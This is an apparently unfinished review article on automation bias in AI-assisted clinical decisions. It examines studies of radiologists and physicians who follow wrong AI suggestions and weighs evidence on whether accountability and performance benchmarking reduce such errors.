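# Accountability and performance benchmarking as safeguards against complacency in AI-assisted clinical decisions

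## What is automation bias in clinical work, and why was benchmarking proposed as a remedy?

Hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) to read mammograms, to spot polyps during colonoscopy and, more recently, to suggest diagnoses. In most of these uses, the software marks a region of an image or proposes an answer, and a clinician decides whether to accept it. This often works well. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed studies of AI-assisted diagnosis, including a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women to AI-supported or standard reading of their screening mammograms. AI-supported reading found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced the reading workload by 44%.

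Clinicians who use AI are there partly to catch its mistakes, but they are not very good at it. They accept wrong advice, or they overlook a problem because the software did not flag it. One proposed remedy is to hold them accountable by measuring each clinician's performance, comparing it with a standard or with colleagues' performance, and continuing to report the results back. This proposal appeared in a 2023 editorial in *Radiology* about an experiment in which radiologists misread most of the mammograms that came with a wrong AI suggestion. Few researchers have tested the whole proposal on clinicians who use AI.

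### Bias, complacency and two kinds of error

Automation bias is the tendency to favour an automated system's output over other available evidence, including one's own judgement. Researchers first described it in aviation, as Sánchez notes, and later found it in clinical decision support. Complacency means checking an automated system less often than its error rate and the stakes warrant.

Automation bias and complacency often occur together, but not always. A radiologist who studies an image closely, sees nothing suspicious, and then reports it as suspicious because the software did shows automation bias without complacency. Nobody can check everything, so leaving some outputs unchecked is not in itself a fault. Whether a radiologist who signs off a scan after a glance at the software's verdict is complacent depends on how often the software errs and how serious a miss would be.

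Automation bias leads to two kinds of error. One is the commission error, in which a clinician follows automated advice that is wrong. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease consultation, cites a study of electrocardiograms that a computer had misread as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong reading in a quarter of cases, and in 10% the patient received unnecessary heart-rhythm drugs and blood thinners.

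An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) measured this in ten readers from the English breast screening service, with a median of 14 years' experience. A camera tracked their eyes as they read 60 mammograms unaided and, six weeks later, the same 60 with a commercial AI system that marked suspicious regions. The investigators had deliberately filled the set with AI failures, including 14 cancers that the system did not flag. On those cancers, the readers' median sensitivity (the share they caught) fell from 71% unaided to 39% with AI. Their eyes also settled on these images slightly less often, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47.

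The same readers did better with AI on the 14 normal mammograms that the system had wrongly marked. They correctly cleared 39% of them, against 21% unaided, so the false prompts did not lead them into commission errors. However, readers who had become less willing to recall anyone for further tests would show both this improvement and the fall in sensitivity, and the AI-assisted round always came second. The missing prompts may therefore not account for the entire fall. It is still large, and it occurred among experienced readers on the cases where a human check matters most.

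### The mammography experiment

The benchmarking proposal responded to an earlier study with a different design. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a category on the BI-RADS scale, the standard system for reporting breast images. The categories include 1 for no abnormality and 5 for a probable cancer, and they help determine what happens to the patient next. Beside each mammogram, the radiologists saw a category supposedly suggested by an AI system.

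The investigators chose the suggestions themselves instead of using a real AI system, which let them control exactly when the "AI" was wrong. On the first ten mammograms it was always right, so that the radiologists would come to trust it. On the remaining 40 it was wrong 12 times.

*Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), Breastcancer.org's account for patients, gives each group's size and experience with mammograms. The accuracy figures come from Dratsch and colleagues.

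| Group | Readers | Experience reading mammograms | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inexperienced | 11 | 0 to 2 months | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | about 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | about 11 years | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the AI's suggestion was correct. When it was wrong, inexperienced readers correctly read an average of two or three of the twelve mammograms, and very experienced readers five or six. Experience helped, but even radiologists with a decade of mammography experience misread more than half on average.

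The last column of the table shows what later studies would call an error-catch rate, the share of cases with wrong AI output in which the clinician still decides correctly. Catching errors is one half of appropriate reliance, which means accepting AI advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. These radiologists were much better at accepting correct advice than at rejecting wrong advice.

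The inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that rated the breast as more suspicious than it was. Their average bias score on such cases was 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced and 1.2 for the very experienced. The inexperienced readers were also less confident in their own ratings, according to *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* (2023), a report by the radiology news site AuntMinnie.

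That report defines errors by their result, so calling a normal mammogram malignant is a commission error and calling a malignant one normal is an omission error. This suits software that only flags suspicious regions, but it fits this experiment less well because every mammogram came with a verdict. A radiologist who accepted a verdict of "normal" for a cancer had followed wrong advice, which is a commission error under the definitions given earlier.

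Sánchez points out that wrong suggestions were far more common in this study (12 in 40) than in systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for any patient. Sánchez concludes that the study shows radiologists are susceptible to wrong advice, but not how large the effect is in routine screening. That seems right. The study also has no unaided baseline, because the radiologists gave all their ratings with a right or wrong suggestion in view. A doctor who had read mammograms for two months at most would probably not have scored 80% alone, so wrong suggestions probably account for only part of the 60-point gap, and the rest is help from the right ones. The eye-tracking study did include an unaided baseline, and it found a loss of 32 points.

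Physicians can also be misled by advice they believe comes from a person. Sánchez describes another experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, labelled either as the output of an AI system or as the opinion of a human expert. It reduced their accuracy about equally under both labels. Part of what is called automation bias may therefore be the ordinary difficulty of setting aside advice when one is unsure, and a remedy aimed at laziness would not address that part.

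### Baltzer's editorial

When the mammography experiment was published, Thomas Dratsch, who led it, suggested showing users how confident the system is in each output, teaching them how it reaches its conclusions, and making sure they feel accountable for their own decisions. His suggestions appear in *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*, from RSNA, the society that publishes *Radiology*. *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy*, a review of software that plans radiation treatment, also names accountability as a possible way to prevent automation bias. The review cites a study in which clinicians dropped their own correct decision for a computer's wrong one in 6% of cases.

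Feeling accountable is a state of mind, and a hospital cannot install one directly. The editorial that accompanied the experiment, "Automation Bias in Breast AI" by Pascal Baltzer of the Medical University of Vienna, named a mechanism. Baltzer proposed four safeguards:

- continuous training and education for radiologists who use AI;
- accountability for radiologists' decisions, through performance benchmarking combined with continuous feedback;
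- transparent algorithms, with validation of how well they work;
- AI as a triage system that runs in the background and offers a result only where it is likely to help.

Benchmarking here means comparing a clinician's measured performance with a standard or with that of peers. Medicine already does this often. In colonoscopy, the usual measure is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which an endoscopist finds at least one adenoma, a polyp that can become cancer. Measuring clinical work over a period and giving the results to the clinicians measured is called audit and feedback. Baltzer's proposal in effect applies this familiar practice to a new problem, automation bias.

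Neither *Breast radiologists impacted by automation bias when using AI* nor *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings*, both of which summarise the four safeguards, reports a trial or any other data in support of benchmarking. The experiment published alongside the editorial is good evidence that automation bias exists, but it provides no evidence about whether benchmarking reduces it. Dratsch and colleagues varied whether the AI's suggestion was correct, but they did not vary whether the radiologists would have to answer for their readings or test what happens when radiologists see their scores.

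The claim also became stronger when it was repeated for patients. Baltzer wrote of minimising the risks of automation bias, but Breastcancer.org told patients that strategies can "eliminate" its effect. Nobody had shown this for any of the four strategies.

The same account describes benchmarking as measuring radiologists' "overall performance". This covers all of a clinician's cases, whether the AI was right or wrong. It differs from the error-catch rate, so a scheme that tracks only overall performance could miss the failure that prompted the proposal.

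### The same problem with language models

Both mammography studies concern software that evaluates images, but doctors now also consult large language models such as ChatGPT, which produce fluent written advice on almost any case. Training, another safeguard on Baltzer's list, might help here, because a doctor who knows that these models produce wrong advice that sounds confident has reason to check it.

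*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (*NEJM AI*, 2026), reports a randomised trial of how AI-trained doctors cope with wrong advice. The trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All 44 physicians had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases using ordinary reference material and recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which they could consult or ignore. Half the physicians received unaltered recommendations, while the other half received a set in which the investigators had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases. The trial's registry entry, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*,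 describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify.

Three physicians who did not know which group each participant was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps. The group with unaltered advice averaged 84.9% and the group with planted errors 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The investigators also scored each participating physician's single preferred diagnosis, using a scale set by Lahore University of Management Sciences that gave 18 points for the best answer, 9 for a reasonable alternative and 0 for a wrong one. The groups averaged 90.5% and 76.1% on this score, an adjusted difference of 18.3 percentage points.

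These averages probably understate how much a wrong recommendation affects a doctor who reads it. Half of the cases in the planted-error group came with sound advice, and according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT at all. The investigators planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how often GPT-4o, by now an old model, makes mistakes on its own.

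As Sánchez observes, the trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it cannot show whether the training helped. Untrained doctors might have done even worse. It does show that doctors were still quite prone to error after 20 hours of instruction. The trial also used written cases, with no patients at risk.

*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation in breast imaging, found a smaller effect in the same direction. Radiology residents assessed cases with a cancer-risk estimate from ChatGPT-4 Turbo that was either correct or deliberately wrong. They chose the right management in 84.0% of assessments with the correct estimate and 67.3% with the wrong one. Their BI-RADS accuracy fell less, from 72.7% to 62.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The decline was mainly among residents early in their training, while advanced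 residents held steady. This is more encouraging about the protective value of experience than the results of Dratsch and colleagues, whose most senior readers still lost 37 points.

### Accountability, responsibility and liability

Baltzer's remedy rests on accountability, which differs from responsibility and legal liability, although people often use the terms interchangeably. Accountability is the expectation that one may have to justify one's decisions to others and may face consequences. Responsibility is about whose decision it is. Legal liability is exposure to a legal claim if a patient is harmed.

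A radiologist who signs a report accepting an AI system's "benign" label for a cancer is responsible for that report, even if nobody looks at it again. The radiologist is also accountable if the department reviews a sample of reports every month and the radiologist knows that any of them may need explaining. Liability arises only if the patient is harmed and brings a claim, perhaps years later. Most wrong readings never lead to a claim, but a monthly review can include readings that harmed nobody.

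A clinician can easily have responsibility without accountability. Rules on medical AI commonly require human oversight, but Sánchez points out that a doctor can satisfy this requirement by countersigning a recommendation without examining it. The report then carries the doctor's name, but nothing in the arrangement gives the doctor a reason to check the recommendation.

Liability is a poor substitute because the law has not settled who is liable. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) notes that the EU's AI Act requires monitoring and traceability but does not settle how responsibility is divided between the people and the system involved in a decision. As Sánchez describes malpractice law, a clinician might face a claim for following a wrong recommendation or for rejecting a right one. The threat of a claim therefore gives doctors little guidance on how carefully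 to check the system's recommendations.

Clinicians can be held accountable for whether their decisions turn out right (outcome accountability) or for how they reach them (process accountability). Benchmarking diagnostic accuracy is a form of outcome accountability. In an opinion article that Sánchez cites, the medical ethicist Daniel Sokol recommended something closer to process accountability. He wrote that doctors should be able to justify accepting or rejecting an AI recommendation on grounds other than that the system produced it, and should write the justification down. Baltzer's proposal, at least as the published summaries describe it, is about performance and does not address the reasoning behind each decision.

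### What the proposal assumes

For benchmarking with feedback to reduce automation bias, a whole chain of events has to take place:

1. Someone measures the clinician's performance, in a way that lets failures to catch AI errors show up.
2. The clinician learns the result.
3. The clinician expects to have to answer for it.
4. Because of that expectation, the clinician checks the AI's output more.
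5. The extra checking catches more of the AI's errors.

Each step in the argument for benchmarking needs its own evidence, because one step can hold even if the next does not. For example, a trial in which feedback improved doctors' prescribing would show that clinicians respond to their results, but not that they would start catching an AI system's mistakes.

Accuracy is harder to measure in a hospital than in an experiment. Dratsch and colleagues knew which 12 suggestions were wrong because they had made them wrong, but a hospital has no such list. Taib and colleagues established the truth about their 60 cases from pathology results or three years of follow-up, and a department that wants to score its radiologists on missed cancers faces similar delays. Even continuous feedback, such as a monthly report, can describe readings from long ago.

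Clinicians can also learn their results without expecting to answer for them, for example when a score arrives by email and nobody ever mentions it. That expectation may or may not lead to checking, a link that psychologists have tested in simulated cockpits. A worried radiologist might instead recall more women for further tests. Checking also takes time, which a clinician with a full list has to find. According to *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, the median reading time in the eye-tracking study was 25 seconds for cases without AI prompts and 34 seconds for cases with four or more.

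Checking only helps a clinician who can see the error. The least experienced readers in the mammography experiment had at most two months' practice. Many of them may have examined the image carefully and still had no good reason to overrule the suggestion. If so, a benchmark would have recorded their errors without preventing them. The trial by Qazi and colleagues is a better test of the idea because the investigators chose errors that a trained doctor should be able to identify. If the physicians missed those errors because they didn't look again, a prompt to do so could help, and the same group has since tried a behavioural nudge for that purpose.

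## Does being held accountable make people check automated advice?

Most of the research on this question did not involve doctors, and some of the findings conflict. In the 1990s, psychologists working with NASA studied why people in simulated cockpits overlooked problems that their automated aids had missed, and whether expecting to answer for their performance would make them more careful. Other researchers later studied accountability in target identification and political forecasting. Two experiments studied physicians who received AI advice, one with six radiologists and one with 96 doctors who took part online.

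### Students and pilots in simulated cockpits

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes in detail a computer task used in several of the agency's experiments. A student watched a screen with four panels. One showed a moving target, which the student followed with a joystick. Another showed a map, and the student pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point. A third showed gauges, and the student had to respond when they entered a red zone. In the last, an automated aid displayed alerts about these events and instructions for dealing with them.

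The experimenters told the students that the gauges and the map were always accurate but the aid was not. During the session, the aid failed to announce six events, each a chance for an omission error, and gave six wrong instructions, each a chance for a commission error. Students could catch every one by looking at the gauges or the map. The task is therefore a clean test of whether people check, but it is easier than reading a mammogram, where someone who looks carefully may still be unsure of the answer.

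*Accountability and automation bias* (2000), by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, reports the main experiment on accountability. Students performed a simulated flight with an imperfect automated aid. Some were not held accountable. Each of the others was accountable for either overall performance, decision accuracy, response speed or target tracking. Students who were accountable for overall performance or accuracy made fewer errors of the kind that automation bias produces. Accountability for speed or tracking did not have this benefit.

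Whether accountability makes people check automated advice seems to depend on what they are held accountable for. A radiologist who must account for the number of scans read in a day has no new reason to check the AI's output, and may well check it less.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick attributed omission errors to lapses in vigilance, meaning that the students had stopped watching the gauges. They attributed commission errors both to failing to take contrary information into account and to believing that the aid's judgement was better than their own. Accountability can plausibly make people more vigilant, but it is less clear that it would help someone who has seen the gauge and still trusts the computer's answer over their own, because that person already has what looks like a good justification for following it.

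*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) summarised two experiments, one with students and one with commercial pilots. In both, participants who saw themselves as accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reported the same pattern.

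The pilots' full results, which Mosier's group published in 1998, were less encouraging. The experimenters had made only some of the pilots accountable, and this had no significant effect on their performance. The benefit appeared only when the experimenters regrouped the pilots by whether they reported feeling accountable. Pilots who did were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

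That second result is only a correlation. Random assignment makes it likely that accountable and non-accountable groups are otherwise similar, but researchers cannot randomly assign how accountable pilots feel. Conscientious pilots probably feel more accountable and also check more, and they might have checked just as much if nobody had mentioned accountability. Pilots could also have described themselves as accountable because they had checked carefully. Their accounts of their own behaviour were not very reliable either. When they explained their decisions, they tended to remember seeing expected cues that had not been there.

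Skitka's report contains similar correlations among 39 students who used the aid. Those who said the aid let them offload responsibility made more omission errors (a correlation of 0.44) and more commission errors (0.66). The students answered these questions after the task, so these correlations have the same weakness.

The instruction worked on students but failed on pilots. The difference may be due to chance, or it may be that airline pilots already work under licences, check flights and incident reports, so they learn little from an experimenter telling them they are accountable. Doctors are more like the pilots than the students in this respect. If the second explanation is right, reminding clinicians of their duties would not be enough, and a hospital would have to add a kind of accountability they do not already feel.

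### Colleagues, reminders and unreliable aids

Skitka tested whether having a colleague present keeps people careful. Of the 144 students in the study, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, as pilot and co-pilot. Both members of a pair were responsible for monitoring the system. The pilot also handled the controls, while the co-pilot had multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

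The experiment also varied what students learned in training. Some learned that they *could* verify the aid's instructions, others that they *must*, and a third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Separately, half the crews saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

On average, crews made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Adding a second person, an on-screen reminder, or an instruction to verify made no detectable difference to either type of error. Training about the errors reduced commission errors to 2.59, compared with 3.84 in the group with standard training, but did not reduce omission errors.

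The experiment is better evidence about shared responsibility than about accountability, because neither student expected to justify anything to their co-pilot afterwards. Two people who share a task can also each leave the checking to the other, which psychologists call social loafing. The results do suggest that having a colleague in the room, or being told to check, is a weak substitute for knowing how the aid fails.

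Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023), in *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, found a similar contrast when people used an AI dashboard to choose between job applicants. The study had 93 participants, according to BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Some received general information about the system, some a warning that it could make errors, and some a reminder that they were responsible for the decision. Participants warned about errors did more to verify the recommendations, but those reminded of their responsibility did not, which surprised the investigators. Participants who checked more also tended to choose more suitable applicants.

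This counts against reminders of responsibility, but not against accountability, because nobody was going to question these participants about their choices.

Accountability may matter more when the aid is poor. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, Shah and Bliss (2017) had 52 undergraduates identify targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among those the experimenters had made accountable. With two levels of reliability and two of accountability, each group can have had only about 13 students, so the result needs repeating. An aid that is wrong 40% of the time also gives its users many more reminders to be careful than most clinical software would.

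In *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, Wilkins (2019) found only two published studies of accountability in people working with automation, Shah and Bliss's and the 2000 experiment by Skitka and her colleagues. He also pointed out that most accountability experiments are short, so nobody knew how long the effects of accountability last, which is a serious gap for a scheme meant to run for years.

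Wilkins's own experiment addressed a different concern, that students behave well because an experimenter is nearby. Forty people played a simulation game with an automated partner and no authority figure present. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The groups differed in how many resources they shared and in their scores, but not significantly in how prepared they felt to justify their decisions. This reverses the pattern in the pilot study, where feeling accountable was associated with better behaviour but the instruction had no effect. The game did not test whether participants would catch bad advice.

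### When accountability improves judgement

The much larger body of research on accountability between people may explain these mixed results. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed when accountability reduces bias, has no effect on it or makes it worse. Accountability helped most when people learned before deciding that they would have to justify themselves, and when they did not know their audience's views.

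Philip Tetlock said in a 2017 interview with Government Executive that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He said the forms that do are specialised and take patience to design. He added that people must respect the audience they answer to and must not feel under pressure to defend what they have already said or done.

The reasoning behind these conditions appears in Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*. They distinguished three ways of coping with a demand to justify oneself:

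- Conformity. People who know what the audience thinks, and have not yet committed themselves, move towards that view. This takes little effort.
- Complexity. People who don't know what the audience thinks try to anticipate its objections. They examine the evidence more carefully and pay more attention to whatever does not fit.
- Bolstering. People who have already committed themselves spend their effort on defending the position they took.

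Only the second of these would help a clinician catch an AI system's mistakes. In Tetlock's earlier experiments, people accountable to an audience with unknown views were less likely to give too much weight to the first evidence they saw. An AI verdict displayed next to a scan is often the first evidence a radiologist sees, so this kind of accountability might also keep radiologists from giving the verdict too much weight, although those experiments involved no automated advice.

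Performance benchmarking could meet or fail these conditions, depending on how a hospital runs it. It could meet them if a radiologist knows in advance that a respected colleague will check a random sample of reports against the biopsy results, and cannot guess what the colleague would say about a particular scan. It could fail them if the reviewer is the head of the department, who is known to think that the radiologists recall too many women, because the radiologist can easily satisfy that audience by recalling fewer. A meeting held only after a bad result is worse still, because by then the radiologist has a decision to defend. As Wilkins notes, people at work usually know who will judge them, so an audience with unknown views is hard to arrange.

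Being held accountable can lead people to conform to the AI's results. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues had six radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays on four occasions and decide whether each patient needed a follow-up CT scan. On two of those occasions the radiologists saw the same AI results, but on one they believed the results would stay in the patient's file, and on the other that the hospital would delete them.

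When the AI was wrong, the radiologists followed it more often if they expected its result to be kept on file. Their rate of unnecessary follow-up recommendations was 86.0% when they expected the result to be kept and 80.5% when they expected it to be deleted. Their rates of missed follow-ups were 33.0% and 26.7%, but the investigators highlighted only the first difference as statistically significant. Without AI the rates were 51.4% for unnecessary follow-ups and 2.7% for missed ones, so the AI's errors had a far larger effect than the expectation that its result would be kept.

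In *Brown researchers study effects of AI on radiologist performance* (The Brown Daily Herald, 2023), two of the investigators, Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird, suggested that the reason might be fear. Baird said that a radiologist may be right to disagree with the AI a hundred times, but the one mistake is in the file. This worry is partly about legal liability, but it would apply to any review in which wrongly disagreeing with the AI looks worse than wrongly agreeing with it. The study had only six readers, so it is weak evidence for the size of the effect, but it does show how a form of accountability might increase automation bias.

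### Judging results or judging reasoning

Psychologists have traditionally preferred to judge people by how they reach their decisions rather than by their results, as benchmarking usually does. They worry that outcome accountability raises anxiety without telling anyone what to do differently. Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates compared it to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter.

Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, noticed that nearly all the evidence for this view came from single laboratory sessions, which gave people little chance to learn. They ran their own comparison during a ten-month forecasting tournament. The 1,850 participants estimated the probabilities of political events, such as North Korea testing a long-range missile by a certain date. There were 137 questions, and participants could revise their forecasts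 until each one closed.

All of these participants received the same training in forecasting and were then randomly assigned to one of three kinds of accountability:

- Outcome accountability, where only the accuracy of the forecasts counted. Participants received a score whenever a question closed, about three times a month.
- Process accountability, where the quality of the reasoning counted. Participants received a monthly score. Half of it reflected activity, such as how often they updated their forecasts and how many links they cited, and half came from other forecasters' ratings of their written explanations.
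- Hybrid accountability, which gave equal weight to both.

Chang and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and what happened, so a perfect score is zero. On a question with two possible answers, someone who gives 75% to the right one scores 0.125, and someone who gives it 50% scores 0.5. When they averaged the forecasts within each group and scored the averages, the outcome accountability group did best, at 0.277, followed by the hybrid group at 0.297 and the process accountability group at 0.330.

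The advantage of outcome accountability over process accountability grew during the tournament. Individual forecasters under the two conditions were about equally accurate on early questions, but those under outcome accountability were more accurate on later ones. Individuals under hybrid accountability did about as well as those under outcome accountability throughout.

Forecasters under process accountability, who had to defend their reasoning, wrote explanations that other people found more useful. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the explanations they saw from the process group, 9.9% from the hybrid group and 8.2% from the outcome group. About 85% of these changes were improvements, whichever group the explanation came from. Asking radiologists to explain why they overruled the AI might therefore help their colleagues learn, even if it does not make the radiologists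 who give the explanations more accurate.

The tournament also had a comparison group without accountability, which did much worse, scoring 0.411 against 0.282 for a corresponding outcome-accountability group. This is weaker support for accountability than the scores suggest, because the groups differed in other ways, and Chang and colleagues acknowledge that they were not well matched. Most forecasters in the accountable groups had received training, although training made little difference when tested separately. More importantly for benchmarking, the forecasters without accountability received no feedback, so some or all of their disadvantage could have come from never learning how they were doing.

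The most useful finding for clinicians is that judging forecasters on their results did no harm over ten months, and hybrid accountability worked almost as well. But the forecasters had advantages that a radiologist lacks, because every question had a definite answer and they learned it soon after the question closed rather than years later. They also had no automated adviser, so the tournament cannot show whether outcome accountability makes people better at rejecting incorrect automated advice.

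### A test with 96 physicians

The closest clinical test is a randomised experiment by Liu and Wu (2026), reported in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. They recruited 105 licensed hospital physicians in China through an online platform and excluded nine who failed attention checks, leaving 96, with 24 in each of four groups. Each physician diagnosed five easy and five difficult written cases adapted from China's medical licensing examination.

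For each case, the physician gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating before seeing GPT-5.2's diagnosis and rationale. If the two diagnoses matched, the physician went on to the next case. If they differed, the physician could revise their diagnosis and then rated their confidence again.

The groups in Liu and Wu's study differed in what they were told about responsibility. The control group received no particular message. Physicians in the full-responsibility group read that they alone were responsible for the final diagnosis and its consequences. Those in the equal-responsibility group read that they and the AI shared responsibility equally. In the dynamic-responsibility group, physicians saw a message about responsibility when they and the AI disagreed, which prompted them to verify and reconsider before deciding.

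| Group | Correct final diagnoses | Difference from control, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) | Gap between confidence and accuracy (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 59.2% | | 0.150 |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% | +0.4 (−8.9 to 9.8) | 0.193 |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% | −9.6 (−19.9 to 0.7) | 0.383 |
| Dynamic responsibility | 71.7% | +12.5 (4.3 to 20.7) | 0.040 |

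Telling physicians that they bore full responsibility made no detectable difference. Sharing responsibility equally clearly worsened calibration, or how well the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy. It may also have lowered accuracy, but that difference could be due to chance. Prompts at points of disagreement improved both calibration and accuracy. Liu and Wu conclude that responsibility should be built into the moment of decision, since a general statement beforehand seems to do little.

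The result for full responsibility is weaker evidence against accountability than it looks. With 24 physicians in each group and ten cases each, the confidence interval runs from a loss of almost nine percentage points to a gain of almost ten. As in the hiring study, the message was about responsibility. No colleague was going to ask these physicians to explain their answers, and a wrong answer had no consequences for them or for a patient. The study tested a sentence on a screen, which didn't help but is quite different from a monthly review.

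With the prompts, each physician got about one and a quarter more diagnoses right out of ten. This gain is unlikely to be due to chance, since the P value of 0.004 remains significant after correction for the six comparisons that Liu and Wu made between groups on accuracy. The cause is less clear, because the prompt combined a message about responsibility with a request to check, and no group received the request alone. Skitka's "Verify" label had no effect, but it accompanied every instruction from the aid, and people soon learn to ignore a label that never changes. A prompt that appears only on disagreement might work because of its timing alone.

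It is also unclear whether the prompts reduced automation bias. Physicians in the dynamic group agreed with the AI more than those in the control group did, and changed their diagnoses in response to it more often. Liu and Wu do not report how often GPT-5.2 was right. A recent language model would probably answer most licensing-examination questions correctly, and if it did, physicians who scored 59% with its help must have rejected a good deal of sound advice. The prompts could then have raised accuracy by leading them to accept more of it. That would be a real benefit and part of appropriate reliance, but benchmarking is supposed to help physicians reject wrong advice. The study does not give an error-catch rate, which would settle the question.

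Two other results are hard to explain simply. The equal-responsibility group also agreed with the AI and revised its diagnoses more often than the control group did, at rates not significantly different from those in the dynamic group. The groups had started with similar accuracy, but the equal-responsibility group finished 22 percentage points below the dynamic group. If the advice was mostly good, more revision should have helped both. Physicians in the dynamic group reported a lower mental workload than those in the control group, which is odd if the prompts made them check the advice more carefully.

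Liu and Wu define calibration as the absolute difference between confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, and correctness, which is either 0 or 1. The dynamic group was wrong in 28% of cases, so its average gap, measured case by case, could be as low as 0.040 only if the physicians had almost no confidence in their wrong answers and almost complete confidence in their right ones. The published figure more likely compares average confidence with average accuracy. If so, it shows that the physicians' overall confidence roughly matched their accuracy, but not that they could tell which of their answers were wrong.

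The design also limits how far the result applies to clinical work. The experiment was open-label, so physicians knew what message they had received and may have guessed what the investigators hoped to see. ISRCTN's *How different ways of assigning responsibility affect doctors when using artificial intelligence* (2026), the trial's entry in a public registry, lists the whole session as taking about ten minutes, which is less than a minute per case, including the final questionnaire. Physicians may also get used to the prompts, as Liu and Wu acknowledge, and a single session cannot show whether they do.

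Liu and Wu entered the trial in that registry in April 2026, after the experiment had ended in January. Registering late can let investigators choose their main outcomes after seeing the data. Liu and Wu say that they had filed their outcomes and analysis plan beforehand with AsPredicted, a separate preregistration service, and had not changed them. The journal's editor judged the risk of bias low but advised readers to be careful. The registry entry also dates the first enrolment to 1 December 2025 and ethics approval to 27 December. A properly run trial would not enrol anyone before ethics approval, but the dates may be a clerical error.

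The timing of the prompts matters more than the registration. These physicians committed to a diagnosis before they saw the AI's, so the software could detect a disagreement. In the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, the radiologists saw the AI's suggestion alongside the image from the start. A radiologist who immediately adopts a wrong suggestion never disagrees with it, so a prompt triggered by disagreement would not appear. It also would not appear if the physician and the AI had independently made the same mistake.

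### Errors that do not come from lack of care

In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) dispute the assumption behind every experiment so far, that more effort or attention could correct over-reliance. They studied an earlier generation of software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, and found that some readers missed cancers with it that they would have found without it. This happened even among readers who said they did not trust the software, so complacency could not be the whole explanation. Alberdi and colleagues give several other explanations, some from their own study and some from earlier research.

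Overload is one way software can cause a reader to miss a cancer, even if the reader hasn't relied on it. Software that detects more cancers usually also produces more false prompts, and the reader has to look at each one and decide why it is there. That takes time and concentration away from the rest of the image. The reader may also dismiss a correct prompt along with the obviously false ones around it.

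Another explanation is that the reader has correctly learned that the software is reliable. If it marks nearly every cancer, an unmarked area probably contains none, and a reader with many cases has good reason to spend less time there. The reader will occasionally miss a cancer that the software also missed, but this may still be the best use of the time available. Being held accountable might lead the reader to search longer, but that would leave less time for other patients.

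Readers may also become less willing to recall patients on their own initiative. A screening programme can handle only a limited number of recalls, so if the software adds some, readers may compensate by recalling fewer of the borderline cases it did not mark. They have looked at the area and noticed the abnormality, but now want stronger evidence before acting on it. The readers in the eye-tracking study by Taib and colleagues may have done this.

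Finally, when an image is ambiguous and people have nothing better to go on, they may depend on the software's output even if they doubt its reliability.

Of the causes that Alberdi and colleagues describe, accountability is most likely to help with social loafing, where people make less effort merely because the software is present. It could fail against the others. In their example, a designer who thinks readers are searching too little requires them to record a provisional decision, and take responsibility for it, before they see any prompts. If readers are already short of time, the extra step could make them search even less. If they have instead become reluctant to recall borderline cases, the rule would not help, because they would have seen the abnormality and decided not to recall the patient.

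## Does measuring clinicians and reporting the results back improve their practice?

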